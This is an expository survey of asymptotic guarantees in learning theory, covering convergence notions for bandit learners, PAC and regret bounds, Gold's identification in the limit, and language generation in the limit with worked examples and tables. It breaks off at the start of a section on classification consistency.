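# Asymptotic guarantees in learning theory: what "optimal in the limit" means and what it says about finite time

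## What an asymptotic guarantee says

An asymptotic guarantee is a theorem about how well a learning algorithm performs as its data or computing time grows without bound. Statisticians prove that some estimates approach the true value as the sample grows, and computer scientists prove that some programs that learn by trial and error eventually choose the best actions. Each theorem is about the limit of an infinite sequence, and changing the first billion terms would not change that limit.

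Practitioners have therefore long been lukewarm about these results. In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore described eventual convergence to optimal behaviour as "reassuring, but useless in practical terms". They pointed out that an agent that quickly reaches 99% of the optimum and stays there may be preferable to one that is certain to reach the optimum but learns slowly. This criticism applies to some guarantees much more than others, because authors use phrases like "asymptotically optimal" for claims of very different strength. Some of these claims allow mistakes for ever. Others come with a waiting time, which in some cases can be computed beforehand and in others exists but cannot be computed.

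### The parts of a guarantee

An asymptotic guarantee has five parts: a learner, a class, an objective, a measure of closeness to the optimum, and a quantity that goes to infinity. Two theorems about "asymptotically optimal" learners may differ in any of these parts.

The learner is a rule that turns the data so far into an output, such as a prediction, a classifier or an action. The class is the set of environments (or data distributions, or languages) for which the guarantee holds, and the designer must choose the learner without knowing which member it will face. The problem is trivial if the class has only one member, since the designer could build in the right answer, but many guarantees become impossible if the class includes every computable environment.

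The objective determines what "optimal" means. For learners that act, the usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state, which depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that chooses an action, or a distribution over actions, from the history so far. Following a policy produces an infinite run of states and actions. The objective assigns a score to each run, and the policy's value is the expected score of the run it produces. In the standard set-up, the learner knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) also adopts this set-up.

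The optimal choice can depend on the objective, as an example from Kaelbling's survey shows. An agent chooses once among three branches. The first soon gives a reward of 2 per step, the second gives 10 per step after a longer wait, and the third gives 11 per step after waiting one step more than the second. If the objective is total reward over the next five steps, the branches are worth 6, 0 and 0. Under a discounted objective, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5 when γ is 0.9. Under a limit-average objective, which is the long-run average reward per step, they are worth 2, 10 and 11. A different branch is best under each objective, so a learner that is optimal for one is suboptimal for the other two.

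Closeness to the optimum is usually measured as a gap, written Δ(t) below: the optimal value minus the value of what the learner does at step t. Authors have to decide whether to score the actions the learner takes while learning or the policy it would hand over if stopped at that step. Palasamudram and colleagues score the policy handed over, so their learner can try bad actions in a simulator without penalty. Authors also have to decide where the comparison starts. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare the agent with the best policy available from its present position. They acknowledge the awkward result that an agent counts as optimal once it enters an inescapable "hell", because no policy does better there.

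An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens as the number of samples or computing steps goes to infinity while everything else stays fixed. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that early analyses of the main reinforcement learning algorithms let the number of samples grow while holding the number of states and the planning horizon constant. In modern problems both are enormous, so a theorem that treats them as constants gives little help in estimating how much data a learner will need.

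### One waiting time for each environment, or one for all

Under a pointwise guarantee, every environment in the class has a time N after which the learner is within ε of optimal, and N may depend on the environment. A uniform guarantee can be stated in nearly the same words but is much stronger, because the same N must work for every environment in the class.

For example, suppose the environments are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in environment k the learner gets everything wrong for the first 10^k steps and everything right afterwards. The pointwise sentence is true, with N equal to 10^k, but the uniform sentence is false, because for any fixed N there is a later environment in which the learner is still wrong after step N. If the class were finite, the longest waiting time would serve as N for every environment and both sentences would be true, but interesting classes are nearly always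 infinite.

The same distinction applies to rates, meaning how fast the error shrinks as the number of samples n grows. Suppose the error in environment k after n samples is (1/k)·e^(−n/k). For each fixed k, the error falls exponentially. But the worst environment after n samples is environment n, where the error is 1/(e·n), so the worst-case error over the class falls only like 1/n. After 100 samples, the error is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ in environment 1 and about 0.0037 in environment 100.

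Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, built a theory of classification on this observation. They call pointwise guarantees "universal". They object to uniform guarantees because the worst-case distribution may change with the sample size, whereas in practice the source of the data stays the same as the sample grows. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, draw the same contrast for predicting numerical quantities and prove that pointwise learnability does not imply uniform learnability.

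The pointwise view describes an observed learning curve better, but it is less useful to someone who has not yet collected the data, because the constants in the bound depend on the unknown environment. In the example, someone who does not know k can tell that the error will fall exponentially, but not when.

### Three learners and 10,000 steps

The remaining distinctions are easiest to see in a two-armed bandit, which is about the simplest MDP with a choice in it. It has one state and two actions, called arms. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The learner isn't given this information in advance, so it has some reason to retry the arm that looks worse. Pulling the bad arm is an error, and the gap Δ(t) is 1 at an error and 0 otherwise.

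Learner A pulls the bad arm only at steps that are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). Learner B pulls it at each of the first million steps and never again. Learner C pulls it at step t with probability 1/t, independently of what happened before.

| Learner | Errors in the first 10,000 steps | Errors in the first million steps | Do errors end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (1% of steps) | 1,000 | Never |
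| B | 10,000 (all steps) | 1,000,000 | Yes, after the millionth step |
| C | about 9.8 expected | about 14.4 expected | Almost surely never |

C's expected number of errors up to step T is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, which is close to the natural logarithm of T plus 0.58. This sum grows without bound, though very slowly. The probability that C makes no error after step n up to step m is the product of the factors (t − 1)/t for t from n + 1 to m, which simplifies to n/m. So after 10,000 steps, C has an even chance of making no error through step 20,000, a one in ten chance through step 100,000, and a one in a hundred chance through step 1,000,000. For any n, this probability goes to zero as m grows, so C almost surely (with probability 1) makes infinitely many errors.

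Someone who watched all three for 10,000 steps would rank C first, A a reasonable second and B far behind. By then B has been wrong at every step, and it will be wrong another 990,000 times.

### Four kinds of convergence

Probability theory has several notions of a random quantity tending to zero. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses four of them to define four kinds of asymptotic optimality. Each is pointwise, since it must hold for every environment in the class, and none specifies a rate of convergence.

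**Convergence with probability 1** means that the sequence Δ(1), Δ(2), … tends to zero on all runs except a set with probability zero. On each run where it converges, the gap eventually stays at or below any given ε > 0. For agents, Lattimore and Hutter call this strong asymptotic optimality. Palasamudram and colleagues use "asymptotic guarantee" for the same kind of convergence in the policies their algorithm outputs. B meets the definition, but A and C do not because their gaps return to 1 infinitely often.

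**Convergence in probability** means that for every ε > 0, the chance that Δ(t) exceeds ε tends to zero as t grows. This condition applies to each late step separately, whereas convergence with probability 1 applies to all late steps at once. C converges in probability but not with probability 1. At step 10,000, its chance of an error is one in 10,000, but the chance that it will make no more errors is zero. B also converges in probability. A does not, because it involves no randomness, so its chance of an error at step t is either 0 or 1 and keeps returning to 1.

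**Convergence in mean** means that the expected gap tends to zero. When gaps lie between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to convergence in probability. The expected gap is at most ε plus the probability that the gap exceeds ε, so if that probability tends to zero for every ε > 0, the expected gap does too. Conversely, that probability is at most the expected gap divided by ε, so it tends to zero whenever the expected gap does. C converges in mean because its expected gap at step t is 1/t.

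**Convergence on average over time** means that the average of Δ(1), …, Δ(T) tends to zero with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter call this weak asymptotic optimality. A learner can meet it and still make infinitely many serious errors, as long as the fraction of steps with such errors tends to zero. All three learners meet it. A's average after T steps is about 1/√T. B's average is 1 for the first million steps and doesn't fall to A's current average of 1% until step 100 million.

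Convergence with probability 1 implies the other three. Neither convergence in mean nor convergence on average implies the other. A converges on average but not in mean. C converges in mean but not on average if its errors come in independent blocks. With probability 1/k, it errs on every step from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1, and otherwise it errs on none of them. The chance of an error at a given step still tends to zero. But almost surely, infinitely many blocks consist entirely of errors, and at the end of each one, more than half of all steps so far have been errors.

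Whether errors eventually stop depends on how fast the probability of error shrinks. If C had erred with probability 1/t² at time t, its expected total number of errors would have been about 1.64. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a finite expected total means that almost surely only finitely many errors occur. Palasamudram and colleagues use this lemma for an algorithm that works in stages. From some stage onward, stage k fails with probability at most 1/2^k. These probabilities have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many stages fail. The algorithm does not use or report the time of the last failure.

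### Guarantees with numbers attached: PAC and regret

None of the four definitions gives a bound at any particular step, such as step 10,000. Two other families of guarantee do, and theorists more often use those to compare algorithms.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is a bound, computable in advance, on the number of samples needed to be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents it as the natural measure when one spends a fixed budget of samples on learning and then builds a policy from the data. For a learner that never stops, the bound can be taken to mean that at every sample size from N onward, the current policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. N depends on ε and δ but is the same for the whole class. For the bandit above, C meets this condition with N equal to 1/δ,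 which is 100 steps for 99% confidence. A fails because it could be stopped on a perfect square, however large N is. B meets the condition with N just over a million.

In reinforcement learning, "PAC" often means something else. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, count the episodes in an infinite run where the gap exceeds ε, and require the count to stay below a known bound with probability at least 1 − δ. C no longer qualifies, because its count is almost surely infinite. Conversely, a learner that makes exactly one error, at step k in environment k, meets this definition with an error count of 1 in every environment, but has no common waiting time.

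Regret is the total reward lost up to time T compared with the best policy. In the bandit, it is the number of errors so far. Regret is sublinear when regret divided by T tends to zero as T grows. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) covers tasks written in linear temporal logic, a language for properties of infinite runs such as "always P" or "eventually P". It calls any learner "regret-free" if its regret grows sublinearly with the number of episodes. The term slightly overstates the guarantee, since A qualifies despite making 1,000 errors in its first million steps and more after that.

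Dann and colleagues point out that a bound on total regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many minor ones, so a medical system with optimal regret could still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients. They also note that a PAC bound for one fixed ε allows a learner to remain ε/2 short of optimal in every episode, and that many PAC algorithms stop improving once they are within ε of optimal.

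Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite error count, for small enough ε, on every two-armed bandit with random 0-or-1 payoffs. Suppose the arms pay off with probability 1/2 + ε and 1/2, and the learner pulls the worse arm only finitely often. If the second arm's probability is raised to 1/2 + 2ε, it becomes the better arm. With some positive probability, the learner still sees the same early results as before, abandons that arm, and loses reward at a constant rate forever. Sublinear expected regret therefore requires pulling both arms infinitely often. When payoffs are random and the learner is scored on what it does, it must keep checking both arms to avoid getting stuck on the worse one, so the endless errors of A and C are not just bad design.

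Chen and colleagues note that regret bounds can be converted into PAC bounds under suitable conditions. The usual method is to draw one of the first T policies at random and keep it, which gives an expected gap equal to the expected regret divided by T. A policy drawn at random from A's first 10,000 steps is optimal with probability 99%, even though A never settles on the optimal policy. Deriving a regret bound from convergence takes more care, because regret compares the learner with a policy that was good from the start. Leike and colleagues proved that optimality in mean implies sublinear expected regret if the environment lets a late switch to the optimal policy recover most of the value, and if the discounting is steady and does not give too much weight to the distant future. They also showed that the converse fails, using a learner much like A that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.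 Its regret grows only logarithmically, but its gap does not converge to zero.

Dann and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, Uniform-PAC, and gave an algorithm that meets it. The criterion requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound on the number of errors holds for every ε simultaneously. This implies convergence to the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, and regret of order √T (up to logarithmic factors) when the bound grows like 1/ε². In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected that an algorithm that meets this criterion may still play a terrible policy very late, because the bound limits how many errors occur but not when. They require instead that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap at every step t stays below a known function of t. For bandits, the best achievable function shrinks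 like 1/√t. They proved that this requirement is strictly stronger than Uniform-PAC.

B meets even this definition, the strictest available, despite having the worst record after 10,000 steps. Its gap never exceeds 1000/√t, because that expression is at least 1 for the first million steps and the gap is zero afterwards. The rate is the best possible, and the only problem is the constant of 1,000. B's total errors stay above A's until step 10¹², and above C's expected total until a step whose number has more than 434,000 digits.

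The table compares the definitions. Gaps lie between 0 and 1, and "error" means a positive gap. The last column refers to the single bandit above and assumes that B's million steps are known beforehand.

| Definition | Order of quantifiers | Can errors recur for ever? | Waiting time known in advance? | What it implies | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform last-iterate | One function F; for every environment, with probability ≥ 1 − δ, for every t: gap ≤ F(δ, t) | Only below a shrinking bound | Yes, if F tends to zero | Uniform-PAC and sublinear high-probability regret, if F shrinks like a power of 1/t | B |
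| Uniform-PAC | One function F; for every environment, with probability ≥ 1 − δ, for every ε: at most F(ε, δ) errors above ε | Not above any fixed ε, with probability ≥ 1 − δ | The number of errors, not their dates | Error-count PAC at every ε; convergence with probability ≥ 1 − δ; regret near √T if F grows like 1/ε² | B |
| PAC, error count | Fixed ε and δ, one bound F; for every environment, with probability ≥ 1 − δ: at most F errors above ε | Yes, if no larger than ε | The number of errors, not their dates | No sublinear regret bound for all T | B |
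| PAC, sample size | For every ε and δ one N; for every environment and every n ≥ N: gap ≤ ε with probability ≥ 1 − δ | Yes | Yes | Convergence in probability, if one learner serves all ε and δ | B, C |
| With probability 1 | For every environment, almost every run and every ε, some N; for every t ≥ N: gap ≤ ε | Not above any fixed ε | No | Convergence in probability, in mean and on average | B |
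| In probability, or in mean | For every environment, ε and δ, some N; for every t ≥ N: gap ≤ ε with probability ≥ 1 − δ | Yes | No | Sublinear expected regret, if the environment allows recovery and the discounting is steady and short-sighted enough | B, C |
| On average over time | For every environment, almost every run and every ε, some N; for every T ≥ N: average gap ≤ ε | Yes | No | Sublinear expected regret, if the gap is the reward lost at that step | A, B, C |
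| Sublinear expected regret | For every environment and ε, some N; for every T ≥ N: expected regret ≤ εT | Yes | Only with an explicit bound for the whole class | Sample-size PAC for a policy drawn at random from the run, given such a bound | A, B, C |

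## Being right eventually without knowing when

The strictest pointwise guarantees allow only finitely many mistakes. From some step onward the learner is always right, but nobody can say beforehand which step, and the learner may be unable to tell when it has reached it. Logicians and computer scientists worked out this idea in the 1960s, first for computation and then for learning a language from examples.

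A decision procedure normally takes a number as input, prints "yes" or "no", and stops. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) let the procedure "change its mind" any finite number of times and treated its last answer as its verdict. This makes some undecidable questions answerable. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether the program ever halts, but a trial-and-error procedure can print "no", run the program, and print "yes" if the program halts. The procedure changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always correct. But someone who has seen only a "no" after a billion steps still can't tell whether that answer is final.

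E. Mark Gold's paper on the same idea, "Limiting recursion", appeared in the same issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Two years later Gold applied the idea to learning.

### Gold's theorem

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), Gold defined a language as a set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all valid programs. The learner knows a class of possible languages but not which one is the target. A teacher shows it only strings from the target, one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every string in the target eventually appears. After each string the learner names a language, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some step onward, it always names the target. To identify a class, it must do this for every language in the class and every order of presentation.

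A learner that always guesses exactly the set of strings it has seen so far identifies the class of all finite languages in the limit.

1. Each string of the target appears at some step. Let N be the step by which all of them have appeared at least once.
2. From step N onward, the set of strings seen is the whole target, and the teacher has nothing new to show.
3. So the learner names the target at step N and at every later step.

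N depends on the order of presentation as well as the target. If the target is {a, b}, the teacher may show a for a billion steps before showing b. During that time the learner will name {a}, and its data will be the same as if {a} were the target. A cleverer learner would have the same difficulty, because any finite set of strings is a language in the class and also part of larger ones. Whenever a learner announces that it has finished, it may be wrong. Gold also considered a stricter standard that requires the learner to announce correctly that it has finished, and the class of finite languages does not meet it.

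Now add one infinite language, the language of all strings, to the class. Suppose some learner still identifies every finite language. The teacher lists all strings as s₁, s₂, s₃, … and does the following.

1. Show s₁ again and again. This is a proper presentation of {s₁}, so the learner must eventually name {s₁}.
2. When it does, switch to showing s₂ again and again. The whole sequence is now a proper presentation of {s₁, s₂}, so the learner must eventually name {s₁, s₂}.
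3. When it does, switch to s₃, and continue in the same way. Every stage ends after finitely many steps.
4. Over the infinite run every string appears, so the run is a proper presentation of the language of all strings. But the learner has named a finite language infinitely often, so it has not converged to the right answer.

Therefore, no learner can identify this larger class, even with unlimited computing power. The theorem also rules out identifying the class of regular languages (those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise), because it includes every finite language and the language of all strings. The same is true of the context-free languages, which are generated by the standard kind of grammar for nested structures such as matching brackets.

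Positive examples can never correct an overgeneralisation. If the learner guesses "all strings" when the target is finite, every later example will agree with the guess. The learner can avoid this problem if the teacher also shows invalid strings, labelled as such. It can guess "all strings" until it sees an invalid one, and from then on guess the set of valid strings seen so far.

In 1980, Dana Angluin found exactly which classes of languages are identifiable from positive examples. Her condition, as restated in *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024), requires every language L in the class to have a finite subset S such that no language in the class contains S and is a proper subset of L. A finite language can serve as its own S. But in a class that contains every finite language, the language of all strings has no such S, because every finite S is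 itself a smaller language in the class.

### Producing valid strings without naming the language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's setting but changes the goal. At each step the learner outputs a string instead of naming a language, and it still gets no feedback. It generates in the limit if, from some step t* onward, every output is a string in the target language that has not yet been shown. Every language in the class must be infinite, since otherwise the learner would run out of new strings.

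One of their examples shows how much easier this goal is. The "strings" are whole numbers, and the class contains every arithmetic progression, both one-way (3, 7, 11, …) and two-way (…, −1, 3, 7, …). An argument much like Gold's shows that no learner can identify this class. But a learner that has seen 3 and 11 can output 19, 27, 35 and so on, because these numbers belong to every progression that contains both 3 and 11. Its outputs are correct from the second distinct example onward, whichever progression is the target.

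The data are the same for both tasks, so the difference comes entirely from the goal. An identifier fails if it settles on too small a language, so at some point it must switch to a larger one, and Gold's teacher exploits the uncertainty about when to switch. A generator can work from too small a language without failing, provided the language is infinite and lies inside the target.

In many classes, though, no unseen string is certain to be safe. One example is the class of all sets of positive integers that leave out only finitely many numbers. After any finite number of examples, each number not yet shown is missing from some language that fits the data, so any new number the learner generates could be wrong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan nevertheless proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable class, meaning any class whose languages can be listed as L₁, L₂, L₃ and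 so on. The regular languages form such a class, and so do the context-free languages.

A learner that always generates from the first language on the list consistent with the data can fail if a language listed before the target contains it. If L₁ is the positive integers and the target is the even ones, every example is also in L₁, so the learner never rules out L₁ and may output odd numbers forever.

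Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by using critical languages. A language is consistent if it contains every string shown so far. A consistent language is critical if it is a subset of every consistent language before it on the list. At step t the learner considers only the first t languages, takes the last critical one, and outputs its smallest member not yet shown.

Suppose the list is L₁ = the positive integers, L₂ = the multiples of 3, L₃ = the even numbers and L₄ = the multiples of 4. The target is L₃, and the teacher begins with 12, 24, 36, 4, 2.

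| Step | Number shown | Critical languages | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | L₁ | 1 | No |
| 2 | 24 | L₁, L₂ | 3 | No |
| 3 | 36 | L₁, L₂ | 3 | No |
| 4 | 4 | L₁, L₃, L₄ | 8 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | L₁, L₃ | 6 | Yes |

At step 3 the target is consistent but not critical, because it is not a subset of L₂. The number 4 rules out L₂, so the target becomes critical. At step 4 the learner generates from L₄, which is the wrong language, but its output is still valid.

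The general proof works the same way. Only finitely many languages come before the target on the list. Each one either contains the whole target or is missing some string in it. The teacher must eventually show the missing string, which rules that language out. Once all such languages are ruled out, the target is always critical. When the learner considers enough of the list to include the target, the last critical language is either the target or a later one, and a later critical language is by definition a subset of the target. Every output from then on is therefore valid. On an infinite list, the learner may keep switching languages forever without finding out which one is the target.

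No algorithm can decide in general whether one infinite language is a subset of another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore gave a second version, which compares only finite portions of the languages and gradually enlarges those portions. It only needs to be able to check whether a given string is in Lᵢ.

The learner can lose breadth even as it succeeds, since it may end up generating from increasingly sparse subsets of the target. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For some countable class of regular languages, no learner can stop looking at examples at some point and still generate everything in the target that has not yet appeared, while making only finitely many mistakes.

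### What the waiting time may depend on

In the example above, the teacher could have shown multiples of 6 for a billion steps before showing 4, and the learner would have answered 3 nearly every time. The learner's t* depends on the target and on the order of presentation. Li and colleagues (2024) defined two stronger guarantees by restricting this dependence. Both count only distinct strings, so the teacher cannot delay the learner by repeating strings.

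| Guarantee | t* may depend on | Classes that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform generation | The class only | Those with finite closure dimension, including every finite class |
| Non-uniform generation | The class and the target | Every countable class and some uncountable ones |
| Generation in the limit | The class, the target and the order of presentation | All of these and some further uncountable ones |

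The closure dimension is the largest number of distinct examples for which the languages consistent with them can have only finitely many strings in common. Once the learner has seen more distinct examples than that, the consistent languages always share infinitely many strings, and the learner can safely output those. In the four-language example, every multiple of 12 belongs to all four languages, so a learner that outputs unseen multiples of 12 is right from the first step.

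The class of sets that leave out finitely many numbers has infinite closure dimension, so no uniform guarantee is possible, but a non-uniform guarantee is easy to achieve. After n distinct examples, the learner outputs an unseen number greater than n. If the largest missing number is 500, the learner is right from the 500th distinct example onward, whatever order the examples come in.

Li and colleagues (2024) and Charikar and Pabbaraju independently proved that every countable class allows non-uniform generation. But Charikar and Pabbaraju showed that no general method can achieve this using only questions of the form "is this string in Lᵢ?", even for classes of two languages. A method limited to such questions cannot always determine whether two languages share finitely or infinitely many strings.

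A small amount of noise can also break these stronger guarantees. In *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, Li and Zhang (2026) constructed a class that allows uniform generation from clean data but not even non-uniform generation if the teacher may include one false string. Allowing any larger fixed number of false strings does not further limit what is possible. Their class has to be uncountable, because earlier work showed that countable classes keep the non-uniform guarantee when the waiting time may also depend on the amount of noise.

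### How many examples are enough

Every finite class has a uniform waiting time, but the proof doesn't indicate how long it is. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, calculated it for several standard types of language. They start from the fact that the number of examples needed is one more than the size of the largest finite intersection of languages in the class. If some languages share exactly n strings, the teacher can show all n, and any new string the learner outputs will be missing from at least one of those languages. If n is the largest such number, then after n + 1 examples, the languages consistent with them must share infinitely many strings.

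For context-free languages, no algorithm can compute this number, even for a class of two languages. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any Turing machine (a formal model of a computer program) into a pair of grammars. Each grammar enforces part of the requirement that every step of the machine's run follow correctly from the one before, so any string that both generate is a complete record of the run until the machine halts. Each step in the record ends with one of two interchangeable separators, so a machine that halts after t steps gives exactly 2^t shared strings.

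Suppose an algorithm could take two grammars and compute a sufficient number of examples, m. We could then find out whether the machine ever halts by running it for t steps, where 2^t is at least m. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will, because halting later would create more than m shared strings. This would solve the halting problem, so there is no such algorithm. Each pair of grammars has a finite waiting time, but no general method can compute even an upper bound on it. For these particular pairs, a trial-and-error procedure like Putnam's does find the number. It prints 1, runs the machine, and prints 2^t + 1 if the machine halts after t steps, but as before, nobody can tell whether a 1 is final.

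For simpler languages, the bounds are computable but often enormous. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, collect the earlier bounds and add one for partially ordered languages, which are recognised by machines that never return to a state they have left. Locally threshold testable languages are defined by how a string begins and ends and how often certain short substrings occur in it. The table applies the formulas to a two-letter alphabet. N is the number of languages, and s is the largest number of states or, for locally threshold testable languages, the length of the description.

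| Type of language | Examples that suffice | N = 2, s = 10 | N = 3, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially ordered | 2^(N(s − 1) + 1) | 524,288 | about 268 million |
| Regular | 2^(s^N) | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Locally threshold testable | 2^(3r(r² + 1)²), with r = sN | 2^9,648,060 | 2^73,062,090 |
| Context-free | Not computable | – | – |

These are worst cases, and a particular class may need far fewer. Arenas and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound for regular languages, so the double exponential is not an artefact of the method. The locally threshold testable bound grows more slowly with N, as a single exponential, but it is much larger in both numerical columns. When s is 10, it is the smaller of the two only for eleven or more languages. Arenas and colleagues also proved an exponential lower bound for generation from a family of pattern languages. Angluin had shown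 that this family is identifiable in Gold's sense, so the lower bound for generation can be exponential even when Gold's harder task is achievable.

Some small changes to the setting affect these bounds much more than others. According to Butoi and Cotterell, k false strings in the data add at most kN examples to the bounds. One truthful answer to the question "is this string in the target?" can have a much larger effect, cutting the bound from 524,288 to 1,024 for two partially ordered languages with ten states each. None of these changes makes the context-free bound computable.

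### How many mistakes before the last one

A learner that makes its last mistake after 10³⁰ examples may still be useful if it makes very few mistakes in total. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, illustrate this with two languages that share exactly n strings. The teacher can force a mistake at step n + 1, however large n is, but a learner that outputs only shared strings until they run out will make no other mistake.

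They proved that, for any class of N languages, some learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down. For a thousand languages that is nine. The learner starts by giving every language a weight of 1. At each step it outputs an unseen string, chosen so that the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. When the teacher shows the next string, the learner discards the languages that lack it and doubles the weight of those that contain it but lack the learner's output. The total weight never rises, because the languages containing the output weighed at least as much as those containing the teacher's string. Each mistake doubles the target's weight, so after m mistakes it is 2ᵐ. The total started at N, so 2ᵐ is at most N, and m is at most log₂ N.

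A modified version also makes its last mistake as early as possible. So for each of the context-free pairs above, some learner makes at most one mistake, but no algorithm can compute from the grammars a step after which there is no more risk of a mistake. These results ignore computing time. *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) has since introduced a version of the model that limits it.

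For an infinite list, Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a learner can keep its number of mistakes proportional to log i when the target is Lᵢ. But any learner that matches the waiting times of Charikar and Pabbaraju's algorithm must make a number of mistakes proportional to i for some classes.

An eventual guarantee is also logically independent of good performance over a fixed period. In *No-Regret Language Generation*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2026) count the mistakes a learner makes by step T in the worst case over all targets and orders of presentation, and ask whether this number grows more slowly than T. Two of their examples show that this standard neither implies generation in the limit nor follows from it.

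In one example, the possible strings come in separate blocks, with n strings in block n. Each language contains everything except at most one string from each block. If the learner knows that it will run for 1,000 steps, it can choose a block of 2,000 strings and output a different unseen one each time. Only one string in the block can be invalid, so it makes at most one mistake. The same works for any other horizon. But a learner that runs for ever uses up every block and has to keep moving to new ones, and in each block one of its outputs may turn out to be the excluded string. No learner can guarantee a last mistake. (The class is uncountable, so this does not contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem.)

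A learner with no fixed horizon can still make very few mistakes here by working in phases of 10 steps, 100 steps, 1,000 steps and so on, and choosing a large enough fresh block for each phase. It makes at most one mistake per phase, so at most six in the first million steps. With faster-growing phases, the number of mistakes can grow as slowly as anyone likes.

The other example is the class of sets that leave out finitely many numbers. It allows generation in the limit, and even non-uniform generation. Yet for every T and every learner, some target excludes all of the first T outputs, so the worst case is T mistakes in T steps. Someone who plans to stop after a million steps would much prefer the block class, which has no eventual guarantee but leads to at most one mistake.

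Li and colleagues (2026) also found a condition under which a generator can make few mistakes at every horizon. Suppose a learner that labels strings as valid or invalid, and is told the correct label after each guess, can always make at most d mistakes on the class. Then a generator that gets no feedback on its outputs can keep its mistakes by step T to the order of d·log(1 + T/d).

Letting a learner make mistakes forever, but ever more rarely, can also restore some of the lost breadth. In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) allow endless invalid outputs as long as their share of all outputs tends to zero. They consider a teacher who permanently withholds part of the target. When the teacher reveals almost none of the target, their learner still covers close to 100% of it, while the best coverage previously proved for a learner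 that must stop making mistakes is close to zero.

### Random examples instead of a teacher

The long waits in Gold's setting come from a teacher who can withhold the decisive example. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) study a model, first proposed in 2015, in which examples are drawn uniformly at random from the target. The strings are bit strings of a fixed length, so every language is finite. After a specified number of examples, the learner must produce a sampler, a program that outputs random strings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampler's distribution must be within ε of the uniform distribution on the target in total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any set of strings. This condition requires both validity and breadth. If ε is 0.01, at most 1% of the outputs can be invalid, and any tenth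 of the target must receive at least 9% of the outputs.

If computing time doesn't matter, the learner can choose a smallest language in the class that contains all the examples and sample from it. Gold's teacher could keep such a learner wrong for as long as it liked, but random draws are unlikely to do so for long. If a language lacks 1% of the target, the chance that 1,000 draws all miss that part is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The class may contain many such languages, so a richer class requires more examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the number needed scales with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of strings that languages in the class can divide into members and non-members in every possible way.

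Finding a good sampler in a reasonable time is a separate problem. The 2015 method relied in part on an efficient online learner, which labels strings one at a time and receives the correct labels as it goes. Kalavasis and colleagues found a class where efficient online learning is impossible, under a standard cryptographic assumption, but a polynomial-time algorithm can still learn to sample. They also constructed a class where no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to sample, assuming a certain kind of secure digital signature exists. Efficient methods do exist for finding a language in that class that fits labelled data, and for sampling from any language in it once the language is known. A modest number of examples contains enough information to determine a good sampler, but computing the sampler from them takes too long.

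## Learning to classify: consistency, worst-case bounds and rates for each distribution

Most machine learning theory concerns random labeled examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. Each example consists of a point x and a label y that is 0 or 1, and all examples come independently from the same unknown distribution. From n examples the learner builds a classifier, a function that predicts a label for every point. The error rate of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution. The learning curve is the expected error rate as a function of n.

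A concept class is a set of classifiers that the designer fixes in advance. In the realizable case, a guarantee covers every distribution for which the class contains classifiers with error rates of zero or arbitrarily close to zero. In the agnostic case, a guarantee covers every distribution, and theorists measure the excess error, which is the learner's error rate minus the lowest in the class.

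### Consistency without a rate

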